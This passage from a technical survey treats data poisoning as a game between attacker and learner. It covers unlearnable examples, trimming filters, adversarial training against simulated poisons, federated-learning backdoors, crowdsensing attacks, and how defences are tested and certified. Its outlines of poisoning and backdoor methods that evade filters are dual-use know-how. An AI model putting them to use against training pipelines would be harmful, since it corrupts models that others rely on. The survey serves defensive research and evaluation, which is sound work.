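Least-squares regression has no such threshold, since the pull of a point grows without limit as it moves away. The average in the example above is a simple case, where one point placed far enough out can move the average anywhere. A filter that restricts how far out a point can lie would limit its pull.

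An attacker can do harm at poison rates below the threshold, without reaching the chosen parameters. For the harmful models in the table, the thresholds were between 98% and 129%. Yet at a poison rate of 3%, ResNet-18 lost 13.7 of the 21.7 points that it would have lost if the attacker had overwritten its parameters directly.

All these attacks search locally, so the measured losses are lower bounds on the worst case. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) seeks the global optimum for one simple model and notes that an earlier attack had no certificate of global optimality.

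### Data made unlearnable

Sometimes the "attacker" is the owner of the data. A photographer who publishes pictures may want to stop others from training on them, and can alter each one slightly so that a model trained on them fails on unaltered pictures. Researchers call the altered pictures unlearnable examples. As in the 2009 game, the leader, here the photographer, changes all the data, but each change must be too small to see.

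In *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, Liu, Wang and Gao (2024) proved that this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium if the losses are continuous and the model's parameters stay within fixed bounds. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so they let the follower choose any model whose training loss is within a small margin of the lowest possible. The owner prepares for the follower to choose whichever of these models is best on clean data.

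The algorithm avoids second derivatives by replacing the requirement that the follower's model be optimal with a comparison between the model and a copy trained for ten more steps. It measures how much lower the copy's training loss is, then updates the model and the generator that alters the pictures while pushing this difference towards zero.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on the altered pictures classified 13.3% of clean test images correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Trained on the unaltered pictures, it reached 92.4%. An older method that didn't compute an equilibrium lowered accuracy further, to 10.2%. In theory the equilibrium should be the most damaging choice, so probably either the algorithm hadn't reached it or the generator couldn't represent it.

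The owner's main difficulty is guessing how the follower will train. In adversarial training, the learner alters each image to make it as hard as possible to classify, within a limit on the change to each pixel, and trains on the altered images. Liu and colleagues prepared a set of images for each of three kinds of follower and tested every set on all three. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, with the pixel limit on a scale from 0 to 255.

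| Pictures prepared for | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, limit 2 | Adversarial training, limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one (unaltered) | 92.4% | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| Ordinary training | 13.3% | 22.6% | 77.0% |
| Adversarial training, limit 2 | 16.1% | 22.3% | 60.1% |
| Adversarial training, limit 4 | 17.9% | 21.2% | 52.8% |

Pictures prepared for ordinary training offer little protection against a follower who uses the larger limit. When the owner anticipates that follower, the follower's accuracy falls from 77.0% to 52.8%, and protection against an ordinary follower falls by less than five points.

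A follower can also start from a model already trained on other pictures. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested this with models pretrained on ImageNet. The 2024 game's altered pictures still limited a ResNet-18 to 23.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a ResNet-50 reached 71.4%, compared with 86.5% on unaltered pictures. A pretrained model already recognises shapes and textures, so it can learn from the real content instead of the added pattern. Li and colleagues then designed alterations against a pretrained follower, which reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to 14.8%.

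The follower can also start from a pretrained model and keep its early layers fixed during training. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this on a ResNet-18 in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*. Against one kind of unlearnable data, fixing the first two of the model's four blocks of layers raised accuracy from 13.9% to 79.3%, while fixing the last two gave 12.4%. The early layers seem to filter out patterns unlike those in natural images. Alterations designed for one set of pretrained parameters also transferred poorly to other sets. Wang and colleagues propose alterations that resemble real image content in the early layers, and report that these get past this filtering.

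Each side has beaten the other's previous method, but the company training the model has the advantage because it moves second. It can keep the pictures it has downloaded and try every training method invented since, and the owner can no longer change those copies. The company can also mix in clean pictures, and Liu and colleagues report that earlier alterations fail once about 10% of the data is clean.

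### What a naive follower leaves out

A filter can look better than it is when tested against attacks designed for a learner that trains on everything, as in the original bilevel problem. Suppose the nine honest values in the averaging example are the whole numbers from −4 to 4. The table shows how far one attack point moves the estimate for three learners. The second learner discards the point whose removal leaves the smallest squared error among the rest. The third discards any value below −4 or above 4.

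| Learner | Attack point at 20 | Just below 5 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Discards the worst-fitting point | 0 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Uses a fixed cut-off of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

An attacker who expects a naive learner puts the point as far out as possible, say at 20. Both filters remove it, so both appear perfect. An attacker who expects the second learner puts the point just below 5. Discarding −4 then leaves a slightly smaller error than discarding the attack point, so the learner discards a clean value and the damage doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. Even so, discarding the worst-fitting point halves the worst-case damage, from 2.0 to 1.0.

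The second learner is minimising a trimmed loss. If it believes that *m* of its *n* points are attack points, its best response is to choose both the parameters and the points to keep:

$$\min_{\theta,\; |S| = n-m}\; \sum_{i \in S} \ell_i(\theta).$$

For any fixed θ, dropping the *m* points with the largest losses, as TRIM does, minimizes the learner's training loss. But the example shows that a lower training loss can come with a worse estimate.

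A weighted loss is a softer response. If the learner pays a penalty for concentrating its weights on a few points, the best weights take the form

$$\beta_i \propto e^{-\ell_i/T},$$

where a larger *T* makes the weights more equal. In the example, an attack point at exactly 5 makes the data symmetrical around 0.5. The values −4 and 5 then fit equally badly and get equal weights, so a learner that starts from the ordinary mean stays at 0.5. BIG-LID, which gives a low weight to suspects with unusual distances to their neighbours, is another weighted response.

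Trimming the 3% of training points with the highest losses barely weakened the 2022 network attack. Lu and colleagues found that it reduced the damage to the fully connected network from 1.50 to 1.49 points. Sever, a filter that removes points whose gradients stand out from the rest, reduced it to 1.32. The attack points had kept their correct labels and looked much like ordinary digits, so the network could fit them well. The attacker had not prepared for either filter, so these small gains probably overstate the protection.

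### Training against simulated attacks

A learner can also respond by practising. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, generate attack points during training, so that the network learns to classify correctly in spite of them. They mainly address targeted attacks, in which the defender doesn't know the target. The procedure therefore treats random training images as stand-ins:

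1. Take a batch of training images and randomly assign about three quarters of them to a "poison" group. The rest serve as targets.
2. Choose the commonest label in the poison group as the wrong label for the targets.
3. Alter the poison group slightly, so that training on it would push the current network towards that wrong label.
4. Train the network on the altered images and the targets together, all with their original labels.
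5. Repeat with the next batch.

Unlike the real attacker, who has to guess what the network will look like during training, the defender can attack the actual network at every step, so a short search is enough. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, listing the figure without the defence first.

| Attack | What the learner trains | Attack success | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
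| Gradient Matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90%, 0% | 92.0%, 88.3% | 16 min, 4 h 14 min |
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 70%, 10% | 86.1%, 81.3% | 28 min, 2 h 7 min |
| Bullseye polytope | Whole network, pretrained | 80%, 0% | 91.9%, 88.5% | 17 min, 1 h |
| Bullseye polytope | Last layer only | 100%, 10% | 92.0%, 88.6% | 8 min, 40 min |

The defence works, but it lowers accuracy by three to five points and makes training take four to 16 times as long. The success rates also come from few trials, so an attack that fails in all 20 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%.

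The share of images in the poison group strongly affects how often the attack succeeds. When the learner trained only the last layer, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials with a quarter of the images in the group and in 70% with half. In the same test, two filters that look for groups in feature space stopped every attack, reduced accuracy by less than one point and added almost no time. Geiping and colleagues had given the filters the exact number of attack points, and chose this test because it favoured filters. Peri and colleagues' label vote, also given that number, let the attack succeed in 75% of trials.

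Training against the worst attack a search can find isn't always the best defence. For backdoors triggered by a small patch, Geiping and colleagues compared training against optimised patches with training against pieces cut at random from other training images. When the real trigger was a logo, the backdoor worked on 80% of images without a defence, still 80% after training with optimised patches, and 26% after training with random pieces. Optimising the patches took six hours, while the random pieces added no training time. The search for the worst patch probably got stuck, and the random pieces happened to cover a wider range of triggers.

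Bal and colleagues apply the same idea to flipped labels. Their method, FLORAL, trains a support vector machine in rounds. In each round, a simulated attacker uses the current model to rank the training points by how strongly they influence the decision boundary, then flips the labels of a random selection of the top-ranked points. The learner then takes one training step on the changed labels. If the real attacker has already flipped one of those labels, flipping it again restores the correct one. They prove that the process converges to the Stackelberg equilibrium if it starts close enough to it and takes small enough steps.

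FLORAL helped most on a synthetic two-dimensional problem. With 15% of the labels flipped, its final accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 82.3% for an ordinary support vector machine. On the film reviews, with 40% flipped, FLORAL reached 86.4% and the ordinary support vector machine 85.8%. RoBERTa's own classifier, fine-tuned on the flipped labels, reached 77.9%, so nearly all of the improvement over RoBERTa came from putting a support vector machine on top of its features rather than from the game.

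### When the learner announces its filter first

A learner can't finish training before the data arrives, but it can settle on a filter. The game then has three stages: the learner commits to a filter *F*, the attacker places the points, and the learner trains on what survives. In the notation of the original bilevel problem, it reads:

$$\min_{F}\;\max_{\mathcal{D}_p}\; L(\mathcal{V}, \theta^{\star}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}_p), \theta\big).$$

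In the averaging example, the learner makes this kind of commitment by fixing the cut-off at 4. The attacker then does best by placing a point at 4, which moves the estimate by 0.4. This is less than the worst case for either of the other learners. The fixed cut-off does well because the learner chose it knowing where honest values lie, which in practice requires a trusted sample.

Tightening the cut-off to 3 hardly helps. The filter then also removes two honest values, which raises the attack point's share of the data, and the estimate still moves by 0.375.

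Lu and colleagues tested a different reversal, in which the learner commits to a model, rather than a filter, before the attacker responds. At a poison rate of 3%, the damage fell from 1.11 to 0.47 points for the convolutional network and from 2.79 to 2.56 for logistic regression. They conclude that a learner is more robust if it acts before the attacker. However, their test retrains the model from scratch on the poisoned data, so the learner doesn't keep the model it committed to. The result may only show that poisoned points designed against one fixed model do less harm to a retrained one.

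Committing to a filter is different from publishing it. Publishing it can't help the defender in a zero-sum game, because an attacker who doesn't know the cut-off may waste the point at 20. Publishing can help when attacks take effort or resources, as with the filter for vehicle safety messages, because an attacker who knows the cut-off may have no reason to attack.

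## Repeated data collection and several learners

A company that collects ratings, sensor readings or emails every day has to filter each new batch. An attacker can see which of yesterday's points passed the filter and adjust today's, and the company can tighten or loosen the filter in response. In the one-shot radius game, the defender's main protection was drawing the filter radius at random and keeping it secret. Over many rounds, each side can also reward or punish the other's last move.

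### One round of the trimming game

Fu, Ye and colleagues model repeated data collection in *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*. The collector trims each batch by discarding every value beyond a threshold. The attacker knows the payoffs and the previous round's threshold. The collector can play soft, discarding only extreme values, or hard, discarding much more. The attacker can play soft, placing points near the honest data, where they do little harm, or hard, placing them far out. Soft trimming lets both kinds of attack through, while hard trimming stops both.

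Suppose the attacker gains 10 from a hard attack and 2 from a soft one, while hard trimming discards honest data worth 8 to the collector and soft trimming discards data worth 1. The collector loses whatever the attacker gains, plus the value of the discarded honest data. Each cell lists the collector's payoff, then the attacker's.

| | Attacker soft | Attacker hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Collector soft** | −3, 2 | −11, 10 |
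| **Collector hard** | −8, 0 | −8, 0 |

It is an equilibrium for both to play hard. The collector would lose 11 instead of 8 if it alone switched to soft, and the attacker would still get nothing if it alone switched. Yet both would be better off if both played soft.

Fu and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has one action that is better whatever the other does. The comparison is inexact because the collector does better with soft trimming against a soft attacker and with hard trimming against a hard one. Only the attacker has a reason to break a truce. The equilibrium also isn't strictly unique, since the attacker could play soft up to three-eighths of the time and hard trimming would still be the collector's best reply, with the payoffs unchanged at −8 and 0.

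The published payoff table has the wrong signs in the cell where a soft collector meets a hard attacker. With the numbers used here, that cell would give the collector 9 and the attacker −10, but the payoffs defined in the paper's text give −11 and 10, as above. If the table were right, soft trimming would always be best for the collector, the attacker would respond softly, and there would be no dilemma.

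Committing first doesn't help the collector in a single round. If there is any chance of soft trimming, the attacker's best reply is a hard attack, so the collector can't do better than −8.

### Two rules for many rounds

When collection is repeated, the collector can trim softly as long as the attacker holds back and threaten to trim hard forever after a hard attack. Suppose the attacker values each round's gain at *d* times that of the round before. Holding back is then worth 2/(1 − *d*) in total, and a hard attack is worth 10 once. The attacker does at least as well by holding back if *d* is at least 0.8, for instance if there is always at least an 80% chance of another round. The threat is credible because hard trimming is the collector's best reply to a hard attack.

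The truce fails if both sides know which round is the last. In that round the attacker has nothing to lose and attacks hard, so the collector trims hard. Neither side then has any future cooperation to protect in the round before, so the truce fails there too, and so on back to the first round. Fu and colleagues therefore assume that collection never ends.

Their first rule is called Tit-for-tat:

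1. Start with the soft threshold.
2. Measure how contaminated each new batch looks.
3. If the measure exceeds its starting level by more than a set margin, switch to the hard threshold and keep it for all later rounds.

The name is misleading, because the classic tit-for-tat strategy copies the opponent's last move and so returns to cooperating once the opponent does. The inequality in step 3 of the published pseudocode also appears to be reversed, which would punish clean batches.

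The rule is sensitive to errors in the measure. If a hard attack goes unnoticed with probability *p*, the attacker holds back only if *d* is at least 4/(5 − *p*), which is 0.89 when *p* is one half. False alarms also end the truce. With a 5% chance of one per round, the truce lasts 20 rounds on average even if the attacker never breaks it. False alarms matter when users add random noise to their data for privacy, because the noise alone can make a batch look contaminated.

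The second rule, Elastic, punishes in proportion and forgives:

1. Start with the soft threshold.
2. After each round, rate the contamination *q* on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Set the next threshold to (1 − *kq*) × soft + *kq* × hard, where *k* is the strength of the response.

With *k* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.4, the threshold moves a fifth of the way from soft to hard. Fu and colleagues analyse this rule by assuming that the two players' payoffs move like masses joined by a spring, which doesn't follow from the players' incentives. Their analysis predicts endless oscillation, but the update rules in their experiments settle down.

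### Experiments with a scripted attacker

In one test, Fu and colleagues trained a support vector machine on a collection of 600 time series, with an attack ratio of 40%.

| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 96.8% |
| No trimming | 95.5% |
| Fixed threshold, attacker just inside it | 94.9% |
| Tit-for-tat | 96.1% |
| Elastic, *k* = 0.1 | 95.6% |
| Elastic, *k* = 0.5 | 95.7% |

The differences are small. Even if the test used all 600 series, Tit-for-tat's advantage over no trimming would be about four series, and the weaker Elastic rule's would be less than one. In separate clustering tests, not trimming worked best when attack points were rare. The new rules had a clear advantage only when the attack ratio was between 20% and 50%.

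The comparison also favours Elastic because the simulated attacker follows a preset rule. Positions and thresholds are measured in percentile points from a nominal threshold. In each round, the collector sets its threshold to *k* × (the attacker's last position − 1), and the attacker moves to −3 + *k* × (the collector's last threshold). With *k* = 0.5, the attacker settles 4.3 points below the nominal threshold, where the poisoned data does less harm. Against the fixed threshold, the attacker stays only 1 point below.

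An attacker who knew the Elastic rule could calculate each new threshold and place the points just inside it. With *k* = 0.5, the threshold and the attack points would both settle 1 point below the nominal threshold. An attacker facing the fixed threshold already places points there, so by this calculation Elastic would lose its advantage.

Another test varied how greedy the attacker was. Fu and colleagues conclude that an attacker gains more by keeping to the equilibrium strategy, but their figures don't clearly support this. Under Elastic, attack points made up 14.4% of the remaining data for the compliant attacker and 22.7% for the greediest one. The compliant attacker's points lay further out and may have done more harm each, which these shares don't measure. Tit-for-tat also punished the compliant attacker sooner, after 13 rounds on average instead of 25, though an average of 25 is inconsistent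 with the game's stated length of 20 rounds.

### Would a real attacker hold back?

A truce can hold only if the attacker expects to come back and controls all the attack points. If ten attackers act independently, each keeps the gain from attacking aggressively while all ten suffer the punishment, so each has a reason to defect. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attackers collude, for example because they belong to one botnet. A spammer with a continuing business might fit these assumptions, but someone who wants to corrupt one particular model doesn't, because they can behave well until the last batch of data before that model is released.

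Some attackers have a reason to limit their errors even without a threat. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) studies systems that pay contributors only for accepted data, such as oracle networks, which supply outside information to blockchains. The collector first commits to an acceptance rule. The attacker sees this rule, then chooses an error large enough to do damage but small enough for the collector to accept. The rule limits the harm without requiring trust, although the attacker still does as much damage as it allows.

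A learner can also plan for an attacker who always does as much damage as possible. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) considers a model that learns a series of tasks, some of which an attacker poisons. The attacker sees the current model and data, and has a limited budget for shifting the data or making it noisier. With a defence that checks tasks against each other, the learner still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total. Poisoning 10 of the first 100 tasks and 100 of the first 10,000 would fit this condition, but poisoning every tenth task would not.

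Guarantees for a fixed dataset don't necessarily hold when data is collected repeatedly. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) notes that earlier certificates, which are proofs that an attack can do only limited damage, assume an attacker who doesn't adapt as the model changes. It develops certificates for attackers who adapt.

### Attacks that spread between connected learners

In a distributed support vector machine, each node of a network, such as a sensor station, keeps its own training data and exchanges only model parameters with the nodes linked to it. The nodes repeat this exchange until they agree on one model, so an attack on one node can affect all the others. If ten nodes each estimate a number and settle on the average, an attacker who raises one node's estimate by 5 raises the final value by 0.5 for every node, including those with no direct link to the compromised one.

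*A game-theoretic defense against data poisoning attacks in distributed support vector machines* (Zhang and Zhu, 2017) looks for a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither side moves first. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018), the attacker knows all the data, the algorithm and the network, while each node sees only its own data and its neighbours' parameters. The attacker shifts the training inputs at the compromised nodes within a budget and incurs a penalty for each number changed.

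This game isn't zero-sum, because only the attacker's objective includes that cost. But the cost doesn't depend on the learner's model, so the learner can solve an equivalent zero-sum game and prepare for the worst shift. Shifting a point by δ changes its score by at most ‖*w*‖ × ‖δ‖, so the learner has an extra reason to keep the weights *w* small.

In the resulting algorithm, each node repeatedly refits its model against the worst shift and brings it closer to its neighbours' models. Zhang and Zhu prove that this converges for any data and any connected network. An ordinary distributed support vector machine fits the altered data as if it were genuine. However, the algorithm's equations treat compromised and honest nodes differently, so the learner must know which are which.

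In simulations, networks with fewer nodes and more links per node were more secure, as were networks in which every node had the same number of links. Within a given network, the safest nodes had many training examples and few neighbours. These results are compatible because extra links may help honest nodes outweigh a compromised one, but they also expose each node to more neighbours that an attacker could control.

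### Federated learning with the server as leader

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to some of the participants, called clients, and combines the updates they return. Malicious clients can return false updates or train on poisoned data, and the server can't inspect that data.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, make the server the leader. It commits to a policy for combining updates, and the attacker, who sees the current model, learns the most damaging reply. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) set out the approach a year earlier. The server doesn't know which type of attacker it faces. A Bayesian Stackelberg strategy would stay the same even after the updates revealed something about the attacker, so the server instead looks for a policy that works well after a small adjustment:

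$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[J\big(\theta + \eta\,\widehat{\nabla} J,\; \phi^{*}_{\xi}\big)\Big].$$

Here θ is the policy's parameters, ξ is the type of attacker, φ*_ξ is that attacker's best reply, and *J* is the server's total reward. The term η∇̂*J* is the adjustment, a step in the direction that recent experience suggests will raise the reward. The defence works in four steps:

1. Simulate the clients, using a small trusted sample (200 images for CIFAR-10) and a generative model that produces similar data.
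2. Draw several types of attacker, adjust the policy to each, and let each simulated attacker learn a reply to the adjusted policy.
3. Change the starting policy so that the adjusted versions do better, and repeat.
4. Use the policy in real training, and keep adjusting it for the first part of the run.

The table compares fixed defences with a simpler version of this method, which trains against attackers who don't adapt. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that agree with one computed on trusted data, and NeuroClip limits the activity of neurons in the finished model. Each cell gives CIFAR-10 accuracy after 500 rounds, then the backdoor's success rate, both in percent.

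| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | FLTrust and NeuroClip | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8, 10.0 | 71.4, 10.7 | 71.0, 10.6 | 70.5, 10.0 |
| Backdoor | 71.4, 100 | 71.5, 100 | 71.0, 10.6 | 71.1, 1.4 |
| Backdoor with the trigger split among clients | 70.1, 78.2 | 70.1, 80.5 | 66.2, 99.5 | 67.0, 28.4 |
| Split backdoor and indiscriminate attack | 11.2, 18.2 | 70.1, 76.2 | 60.3, 84.2 | 69.3, 21.4 |

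Of these defences, only the learned policy kept accuracy high while greatly weakening the split backdoor, though that backdoor still worked more than a fifth of the time. The policy had trained against each of these attacks separately, so the table doesn't show how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

Against attackers who learn, Li and colleagues used the full Stackelberg version, which adapted quickly. The simpler version adapted slowly on handwritten digits and failed on CIFAR-10. Knowing the trigger was still important, because when the server had to invent triggers for the simulation, the attacker's real trigger worked nearly 50% of the time at the end of training. Reconstructing the trigger from the model during training reduced that rate considerably.

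Later work also adapts over time but doesn't always use a Stackelberg game. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) treats each client's trustworthiness as a hidden quantity, which the server estimates again every round from the direction and size of the client's update and its effect on validation accuracy. A learned policy then decides which clients to exclude or give less weight. Combining evidence across rounds can expose a client who never looks very suspicious in any single round. If each round's evidence is 1.5 times as likely to come from a malicious client as from an honest one, and the rounds are independent, ten rounds multiply the odds that the client is malicious by about 58.

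In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026), the server and the malicious clients move simultaneously. The server chooses how strongly to penalise signs of poisoning (λ), and each malicious client chooses an intensity ρ between 0 and 1. Stronger poisoning does more damage per unit of influence but reduces the client's influence, so the best intensity is

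$$\rho_i^{*} = \frac{R_i + \theta}{2\lambda},$$

capped at 1, where *R*ᵢ and θ are the other terms in the client's weight. If they add up to 1.2 and λ is 1, the client poisons at 60% of full strength. Attack success stayed low even when 30% of the clients were malicious. The proof that an equilibrium exists applies to a simplified game, which only approximates the original.

Players in federated games don't always need to randomise. In the vehicle-safety game of Sagduyu and colleagues, the mixed equilibrium disappears if attacking is worthwhile even against the filter. If attacks succeed 80% of the time without the filter and 20% with it, this happens when an attack costs less than 0.2. The attacker then always attacks, and the defender always filters as long as filtering costs less than 0.6, the harm it prevents.

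### Attackers who hide in privacy noise

In crowdsensing, many people's phones report measurements such as sound levels, and a server estimates the true values. To protect privacy, each phone can add random noise to its reports. The server gives more weight to people whose reports agree with everyone else's. An attacker can report some quantities honestly to gain weight, then lie about others by amounts that look like privacy noise.

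Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Data Poisoning Attacks in DP-Based Crowdsensing*, make the defender the leader in a zero-sum game. The defender sees only the noisy reports and has to guess how malicious ones would be distributed. For each person, it adds up

$$\Lambda = \sum_{n} \log\frac{F^{*}_{a,n}(y_n)}{F_{b,n}(y_n)}$$

over all quantities *n*, where *yₙ* is the report, *F**ₐ is the guessed distribution of malicious reports and *F*_b is the distribution of honest ones. The defender rescales these totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then deletes everyone above a cut-off. At least one person always scores 1, so the rule deletes someone even without an attack.

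The attacker moves second, knowing the rule, the privacy method and some people's true measurements. The attacker chooses the distribution of reports that shifts the estimates most while staying close to the honest distribution and keeping the expected Λ low. Zheng and colleagues alternate between improving the defence and the attack until neither changes much. This search is designed to find a local solution, so a better defence may exist.

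They measure damage by the sum of squared shifts over all quantities. On synthetic data with strong privacy noise, the total without the defence was about 109 for 400 quantities. The typical shift was therefore 0.5, on true values between 20 and 30. The defence reduced the total by 54, roughly half. It reduced the total by 81 against an older attack that didn't account for the defence, so anticipating the defence let the attacker preserve some of the damage.

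On a second dataset, which contains people's ratings of the emotions in short texts, the defence reduced the total by 182, while two fixed defences reduced it by 26 and 51. In its comparison, the paper attributes all three figures to the synthetic data, but the undefended total there was only 109, so it could not have fallen by 182. Elsewhere the paper attributes the 182 to the emotion data, which is probably correct.

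### One attack on many models

Spammers and malware authors rarely tailor an attack to each victim. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu et al., 2018) studies several learners who move first, choosing their linear models simultaneously. The attacker sees all the models, then alters the inputs once and uses the same altered version against every learner. As with the rewritten spam, this becomes poisoning only if the learners retrain on the altered data.

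More learners make manipulation more worthwhile, because one change affects them all. In the earlier insurance example, the honest prediction was 10, the customer wanted 6, and the result was 9. If *n* insurers use the same model and the customer cares equally about each prediction, the result is

$$\frac{10 + 6n/3}{1 + n/3},$$

which is 8 with three insurers and 7 with nine. A defence designed for one learner therefore underestimates the attack.

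Each learner's best model depends on the others', so the solution combines a Nash equilibrium among the learners with a Stackelberg equilibrium between them and the attacker. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so Tong and colleagues replace each learner's loss with an upper bound. The bound includes a penalty proportional to

$$\frac{\lVert z - y\rVert^2\,\lVert\theta_i\rVert^4}{\lambda^2},$$

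where *y* is the true values, *z* the values the attacker wants, θᵢ the learner's weights and λ the cost of altering the data. The penalty grows when the attacker wants larger changes or can make them more cheaply. The approximate game has exactly one equilibrium in which all learners use the same model, and a single convex program finds it. In experiments, these models withstood attacks much better than ordinary regression with a fixed penalty on large weights.

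The theory assumes that the learners know λ and how often attacks occur, and that each learner acts in its own interest. When one learner reduces its weights, manipulation becomes less worthwhile for the attacker, which usually protects the other learners too, but only the learner that reduced its weights loses accuracy on honest data. Learners acting separately may therefore protect themselves less than they would if they coordinated.

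## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

Many of the defences described so far did well against attacks their designers had picked in advance. Gulciftci and Gursoy's proximity test, for instance, had nearly perfect scores against the one attack it was built to catch. To learn how much protection a defence gives, a tester has to let the attacker respond to it.

### A test protocol

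A reasonable test has five steps:

1. Set the attacker's budget. State how many points the attacker can add or alter, both as a number and as a share of the clean data.
2. Set the attacker's knowledge. By default, assume that the attacker knows the clean data, the filter and the training method.
3. Measure three things separately: the accuracy the defence costs when there is no attack, the shares of attack points and honest points it removes, and the harm the attack still does to the trained model.
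4. Repeat the measurements at several poison rates, including zero.
5. Design an attack against the complete defence, search for it in several ways, and report the most harmful result.

Steinhardt and colleagues defend the second step, which may look too generous to the attacker, on the grounds that security shouldn't depend on secrecy and that a determined attacker can often work out a system's details anyway. They only let the attacker add points, because many systems constantly collect new data, while changing stored data requires breaking in. Koh and colleagues also show the attacker the test set. This is realistic when the attacker wants a fake-news classifier to accept one particular website, since that attacker chooses the test cases. If the defender picks a filter at random, the attacker should know the probability of each filter but not which one was picked.

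The last step is the hardest to do well, because a weak search for attacks makes any defence look strong. One sign of a weak search, as with BIG-LID, is that the adaptive attack does less harm than an ordinary one.

### Why good detection doesn't guarantee safety

Attack points differ in how much harm they do. Yang and colleagues found that about 8% of 500 Gradient Matching points accounted for the attack's success. A filter that caught the other 460 points but missed those 40 would have 92% recall and leave the attack mostly intact. Conversely, Peri and colleagues' label vote found only a fraction of the bullseye polytope points but stopped most of the attacks.

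Another problem is that when attack points are rare, most of the points a detector flags can be honest. Suppose a dataset of one million points contains 100 attack points, and a detector catches 95% of them while flagging 1% of honest points. It then flags 95 attack points and about 10,000 honest ones. If the defender can delete or inspect only 1,000 points, the cut-off has to be much stricter, and recall (the share of attack points caught) may be far below 95%. A tester should therefore report recall at the number of points the defender can delete or inspect.

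Most importantly, a detection score describes one set of attack points. A different set may get a very different score from the same filter.

### Five common filters under attack

Koh and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a linear support vector machine and five filters. One filter used a point's distance from its class centre, and another used that distance only along the line between the two centres. The other three used the distance to the fifth nearest neighbour, the training loss, and the distance from the main directions in which the data varies. Each filter removed 5% of each class, and the attacker could add three points per 100 clean ones. An attack counted as successful only if it substantially raised the error whichever filter the defender used.

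None of the existing attacks tested got past the filters, but three new ones did. On the Enron emails, the error rose from 2.9% without an attack to 23.7% under the strongest attack, even with the most effective filter. On film reviews, it rose from 11.9% to 29.2%. The Enron training set had 4,137 clean emails, and the attacker added about 3% more, or 124. Each filter removed about 213 emails, so it could have removed every poisoned email if it had selected the right ones.

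The results for the loss filter show how much the choice of attack matters. With this filter, the error on Enron was 10.0% under an improved version of an attack from 2017 and at least 23.7% under the strongest new attack. A tester who had used only the older attack would have estimated the damage at about 7 percentage points instead of 21.

A strong test needn't take much computation. One of the new attacks raised the error on Enron to 17% in 27 seconds on two processor cores, while another took 286 minutes with a graphics card.

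Koh and colleagues tested their attacks on learners that differed from what the attacker had assumed. In one test they changed the learner's loss function, and in another they let it make only one pass through the data. The attacks remained effective against every filter except the loss filter, which reduced the damage considerably. A stronger penalty on large weights helps against attackers who alter inputs, but here it generally raised the error when the defender filtered by distance from the class centres. The penalty made the model less able to fit the attack points and the clean data at the same time.

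These results cover only linear models, and the attacks relied on the learner finding the best possible parameters, which rarely happens with neural networks. The two text collections, which had many more features than most image tasks, were much easier to attack than two of the image collections, for which some filters have been proven to limit the damage.

Adding 3% extra points can raise the error by 21 percentage points because learners minimise a substitute for the number of mistakes, such as the hinge loss, which has no upper limit. Minimising mistakes directly is computationally hard. If the learner could do it, the error on the clean training points would rise by at most three percentage points. Suppose the best model makes *M* mistakes on *n* clean points, and the attacker adds *m* points. That model makes at most *M* + *m* mistakes in total. The model the learner chooses can't make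 more, so the error on the clean points rises by at most *m*/*n*.

### A limit on the harm from any attack

A certificate can put an upper bound on the harm from every attack within a stated budget, whereas testing can't rule out a better attack than the ones tried. Steinhardt and colleagues derived an approximate certificate for learners that use a fixed filter, which the attacker's points can't influence.

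Take any model θ. Let *a* be its average loss on the clean data and *b* its loss on the worst point that the filter would accept. If the attacker adds ε points per clean point, the total loss of θ, divided by the number of clean points, is at most *a* + ε*b*. The learner minimises the total loss, so the model it ends up with has a total no higher than this. Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean points alone can't be higher either. This works for every θ, and the defender can use whichever gives the lowest limit:

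$$\text{clean loss after the attack} \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \;+\; \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y)\Big].$$

ℱ is the set of points that the filter accepts. Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.04 on the clean points and a loss of at most 0.2 on every point in ℱ. With 30 attack points per 100 clean ones, the limit is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the attacked model can misclassify at most 10% of the clean training points.

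With 30 attack points per 100 clean ones and a filter that used the true class centres, Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% on handwritten 1s and 7s and 10% on pictures of dogs and fish. The strongest attack they found caused an error of 4%, so if the assumptions hold, the true worst case lies between that and the certified limit. On emails and film reviews, the gap between the limit and the strongest attack was much wider. One reason is that a word can only appear a whole number of times in a real text, but the calculation of the limit also allowed fractions.

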